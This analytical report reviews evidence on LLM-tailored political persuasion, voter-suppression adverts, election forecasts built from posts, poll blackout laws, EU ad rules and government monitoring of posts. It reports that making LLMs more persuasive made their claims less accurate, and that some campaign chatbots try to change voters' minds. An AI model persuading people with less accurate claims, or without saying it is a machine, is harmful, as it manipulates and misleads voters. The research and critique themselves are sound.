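In 2022, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested video adverts about two policies on more than 23,000 people. They then showed over 5,000 others either the advert that had worked best overall or one that a model chose to suit their characteristics.

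LLMs can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a fixed set. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 was given up to nine facts about each participant, such as age, education and party. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested generic against tailored GPT-4 messages about immigration and schools on about 3,700 Americans. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 LLMs discussed political issues with almost 77,000 British adults, and some of the LLMs had information about the person's views and background.

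Two other studies measured different outcomes. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* asked people how persuasive they found adverts that did or did not match their personality. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) ran LLM-written adverts on Meta's platforms and counted likes, shares and comments.

| Experiment | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|
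| Tappin and colleagues, as reported in MIT News' *Study* | Up to 70% more effective than the best single advert when based on one trait; no further gain from more traits |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 4.8 points of opinion change, compared with 6.2 for the general message; difference not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | No clear gain; all kinds of message moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points |
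| Hackenburg and colleagues | 0.43 points more opinion change (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) |
| *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* | About 2,490 more people persuaded per 100,000 |
| El Fraihi and colleagues | No significant increase in engagement |

The figure of 2,490 comes from a simulation based on people's ratings of the adverts, not on changes in their opinions. Such ratings can be misleading, as El Fraihi and colleagues found that the adverts people preferred in surveys did not do better online. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites charity experiments in which an LLM's emotional style affected people's trust without consistently changing their decisions to donate.

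The live test used adverts for non-political articles, and Meta's system chose which users saw each advert, so it provides little evidence about whether tailoring changes political opinions.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* is often cited as evidence for microtargeting because GPT-4 argued more persuasively than human debaters when it had personal details about its opponent. But a campaign with access to GPT-4 needs to know whether those details make the model more persuasive than it would be without them, and the much larger British study suggests that they help slightly.

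Other ways of improving a message work better than personalisation. In that study, telling the LLM to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, about five times the gain from personalisation. The methods that made the LLMs more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, about 40% of the original change in opinion remained.

Tailoring messages to traits inferred from posts would probably work less well than in these experiments, where participants described themselves. When Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 tailor messages to the wrong traits, the messages changed opinions by 3.1 points, half as much as the general message. If a program inferred people's traits correctly 70% of the time, and correctly tailored messages changed opinions by 4.8 points, the average effect would be roughly 0.7 × 4.8 + 0.3 × 3.1 = 4.3 points.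 Sending everyone the general message would be cheaper and at least as persuasive.

The evidence supports choosing a message by one broad trait, such as party, more than building a detailed profile of each voter. Posts may be most useful to a campaign as a source of arguments, which it can test on a representative sample.

### Adverts meant to keep people at home

Campaigns can also gain by discouraging an opponent's supporters from voting. In 2020 Channel 4 News, a British broadcaster, reported that the 2016 Trump campaign's database had placed 3.5 million Black Americans in a category called "Deterrence". In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee that investigated Cambridge Analytica complained that the ICO's final letter was too narrow and ignored this report.

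In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) tracked the Facebook adverts that a panel of Americans saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, then checked official records to see who had voted. They looked for adverts that urged a boycott, gave false voting information, promoted third-party candidates or attacked a candidate from that candidate's own side of politics. Non-white voters in mostly non-white counties of battleground states saw the most of these adverts.

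Turnout was 65.9% among people who saw these adverts and 67.8% among otherwise similar people who did not. The gap was 17 percentage points for non-white voters in mostly non-white battleground counties, though estimates for such small groups are imprecise.

This is not strong evidence that the adverts caused the gap, because advertisers chose whom to target and may have picked people already less likely to vote. The researchers adjusted for 35 characteristics, including past turnout, but could not rule this out. The difference was also not significant when they compared the exposed group only with people who had seen other political adverts, or only with people who had seen none. Their estimate of 4.7 million lost votes appears to apply the average effect to every American adult, including those who never saw the adverts.

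*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) found much smaller effects in a randomised test of an $8.9 million online campaign against Trump in 2020. Over eight months, the average person in the treatment group was shown adverts 754 times. Overall turnout did not change, but it rose by 0.4 percentage points among people leaning towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. On this evidence, the researchers thought it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook adverts had decided the 2016 election. But the experiment tested ordinary campaign adverts, and lying to people about how or when to vote might have a larger effect.

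### How a published forecast can affect the vote

An estimate kept private affects only the campaign that has it, but publishing it can also change what voters do, by drawing them towards the leader or convincing them that the result is already settled.

In six British experiments with more than 14,000 participants, Barnfield found that people expected a better result for a party when it had risen in the polls than when it had the same vote share without a rise, even if the rise was well within the margin of error. Series built from posts fluctuate more than polls, so they would produce more false signs of momentum. Biased figures can also affect who wins. In laboratory elections with 375 participants, a candidate won more often when participants saw only the polls that put that candidate first.

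The best evidence on turnout comes from France. Until a change in the law, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had revealed the winner. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimates that this reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points and increased voting for the expected winner. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* found a drop of 3 to 4 percentage points after Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before French polling stations had closed. Forecasts before election day leave more doubt about the winner, so their effect should be smaller.

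A forecast's effect on voters also depends on how the forecaster presents it. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) gave 4,151 Americans the same forecast as either a vote share or a probability of winning. Probabilities made people more certain that the leader would win, and about one in ten mistook them for vote shares. In a separate game that simulated elections, people voted less as the probability moved away from 50%, while vote shares had no detectable effect.

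Evidence that forecasts affect turnout is weaker in real elections. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) showed voters polls suggesting either a close or a one-sided race for governor in 2010, but this did not measurably affect turnout. Westwood and colleagues cite another experiment in which telling people by phone that a race was close raised turnout. A forecast could therefore reduce turnout somewhat, but nobody has shown that one changed the result of a national election.

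Forecasts from posts are especially likely to exaggerate certainty, because they use so many posts. In a two-way race, if the errors follow a bell curve,

probability of winning = Φ( (estimated share − 50) ÷ σ )

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below that value. Suppose the estimate is 52%. The probability depends on how large an error the forecaster assumes:

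- With an average error of 4.8 points, as in Skoric and colleagues' review of social-media estimates, it is 63%.
- With an average error of 1.3 points, like that of national polls in 2024, it is 89%.
- If the forecaster treats 100,000 posts as a random sample of voters and ignores every other error, it is almost 100%.

A confident forecast that turns out wrong can also feed claims of fraud. Before the 2022 Philippine presidential election, supporters of Leni Robredo shared charts of Google searches as evidence that she would win, although polls had Ferdinand Marcos Jr. far ahead. Marcos won by 59% to 28%. Some people then claimed online that the steady ratio between the two candidates' partial counts proved fraud, but statisticians rejected that claim. It is unclear how much the search charts contributed to the suspicion. Anyone who publishes an estimate from online activity should state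 its likely error in advance, especially where people already distrust the count. The risk of feeding fraud claims is greater if a campaign has manufactured some of the online support.

### Do poll blackouts cover forecasts from posts?

Of 66 countries surveyed in 2002, 30 banned publishing opinion polls just before an election, for periods ranging from a day to a month. Whether such a ban covers forecasts based on social-media posts depends on how the law defines a poll.

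French law bans publishing election polls on the day before the vote and on election day. It defines a poll as a statistical survey that questions a sample of people. An analyst who collects posts doesn't question anyone, so a forecast based on them seems to fall outside the ban, though a court might disagree.

British law allows polls throughout the campaign, but until voting ends it forbids publishing any forecast based on what people say after they have voted. This would cover a forecast based on election-day posts in which people announce how they voted, though one based on the previous week's posts would be legal.

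India has taken the broadest view of what a ban on exit polls covers. In 2017 its Election Commission told the media that the ban also applied to predictions by astrologers, tarot readers and political analysts. Under that interpretation, the ban would very likely also cover forecasts based on social-media posts.

A ban that covers only polls could leave voters worse informed. Italy forbids publishing polls in the last 15 days before a vote. If forecasts from posts remain legal then, the public sees only these less accurate estimates, while parties can still commission private polls. A better rule would treat all published vote-share estimates alike and require publishers to explain their methods. Either rule would be hard to enforce, as the Belgian and Swiss reports of French exit polls show.

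### The EU's limits on political advertising

An EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires each political advert to carry a label identifying the sponsor, the election concerned and any use of targeting. Sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for such adverts in the three months before a vote.

The regulation also restricts the use of personal data to target online political adverts. The advertiser or platform must have collected the data from the person concerned, who must have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, the advertiser or platform may not target anyone more than a year below voting age or profile people using special category data, such as their political opinions.

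Cambridge Analytica's method would break several of these rules. Aiming adverts at people whose posts suggest that they are wavering Green voters would also break them, because those people did not supply their data for that purpose and "wavering Green voter" describes a political opinion. Parties can still send newsletters to members and subscribers, provided they do not use personal data to select who gets which message. The regulation does not prohibit counting posts or publishing a forecast, though the GDPR still applies.

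The restrictions also cover the automated systems that platforms use to decide who sees an advert. This matters because an advertiser can influence those systems without choosing an audience. El Fraihi and colleagues found that an advert's wording alone could shift its delivery towards the intended group by up to 8%.

Labels alone might not do much to reduce the effect of targeted political adverts. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-up warnings alongside political adverts matched to their personality, and the adverts kept their persuasive advantage.

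In response, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. Both said the rules were too broad or too uncertain to apply. TikTok already banned political adverts. These bans make paid microtargeting on the largest platforms much harder in the EU, but they also make ordinary advertising much harder for new parties with few followers. Campaigns now have more reason to rely on influencers and unpaid posts, and to monitor which posts spread.

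### Governments that monitor political posts

A government can use the same methods to follow public opinion or to identify individual critics. In 2019 Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, found that 40 of the 65 countries it assessed had advanced programmes for monitoring social media.

Democratic governments also monitor social-media posts. In 2025 the US State Department reportedly began using AI to search foreign students' posts for apparent support for Hamas, aiming to cancel their visas. That June it told student-visa applicants to make their accounts public. In September, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement bought a $5.7 million licence for software from Zignal Labs, which says it analyses more than 8 billion posts a day.

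People who think a government is watching may say less. Three American labour unions, including the United Auto Workers (UAW), sued over the monitoring of visa holders in October 2025. More than 60% of UAW members who knew about the programme told the union they had changed their behaviour on social media. The union had an interest in that finding, but independent studies have found similar effects. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by 20 to 30% after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013. In a 2016 experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some people of government surveillance before asking whether they would comment on a political post. The reminder mainly reduced willingness to comment among those who thought surveillance was justified and believed that most others disagreed with them.

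Repression does not always silence people, however. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel studied Saudi Arabia's imprisonment of prominent critics and found that the critics posted less dissent after their release, but their followers posted more.

Self-censorship also distorts election estimates. Suppose 600 opponents of the government and 400 supporters post about politics. If fear stops half of the opponents from posting, supporters rise from 40% to 57% of the posters, and the government appears to have gained support although no one has changed their mind. As with other silent voters, reweighting by age or region would not correct this.

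### Hearing from people pollsters miss

The argument for legitimate use of posts is that polls leave out many people and subjects. Someone complaining online about a closed clinic may raise a problem that no campaign had noticed. Campaigns and governments can read such complaints without estimating vote shares or labelling the author's politics.

Posts can also reveal problems with the election itself. In several recent US elections, journalists in ProPublica's Electionland project searched social media for reports of long queues and broken voting machines, then checked those reports with voters and officials. A single true report was useful even if its author was not typical of voters.

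Many people never post about politics, so a campaign that relies only on social media will miss their views. Some campaigns now use AI to ask voters directly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations a day and record what people care about. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI", because he wanted more people to feel heard. Voters can decline to answer these texts, but they can't opt out when a program labels their posts without telling them. Some of the chatbots also try to change voters' minds, so campaigns should tell voters at the start that the sender is a machine and whether it will try to persuade them.

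A simpler method may be enough for a council candidate in a ward that has never been polled. The candidate could spend an afternoon reading 200 local posts about a bus route, without recording who wrote them, and then ask residents about the buses while canvassing.
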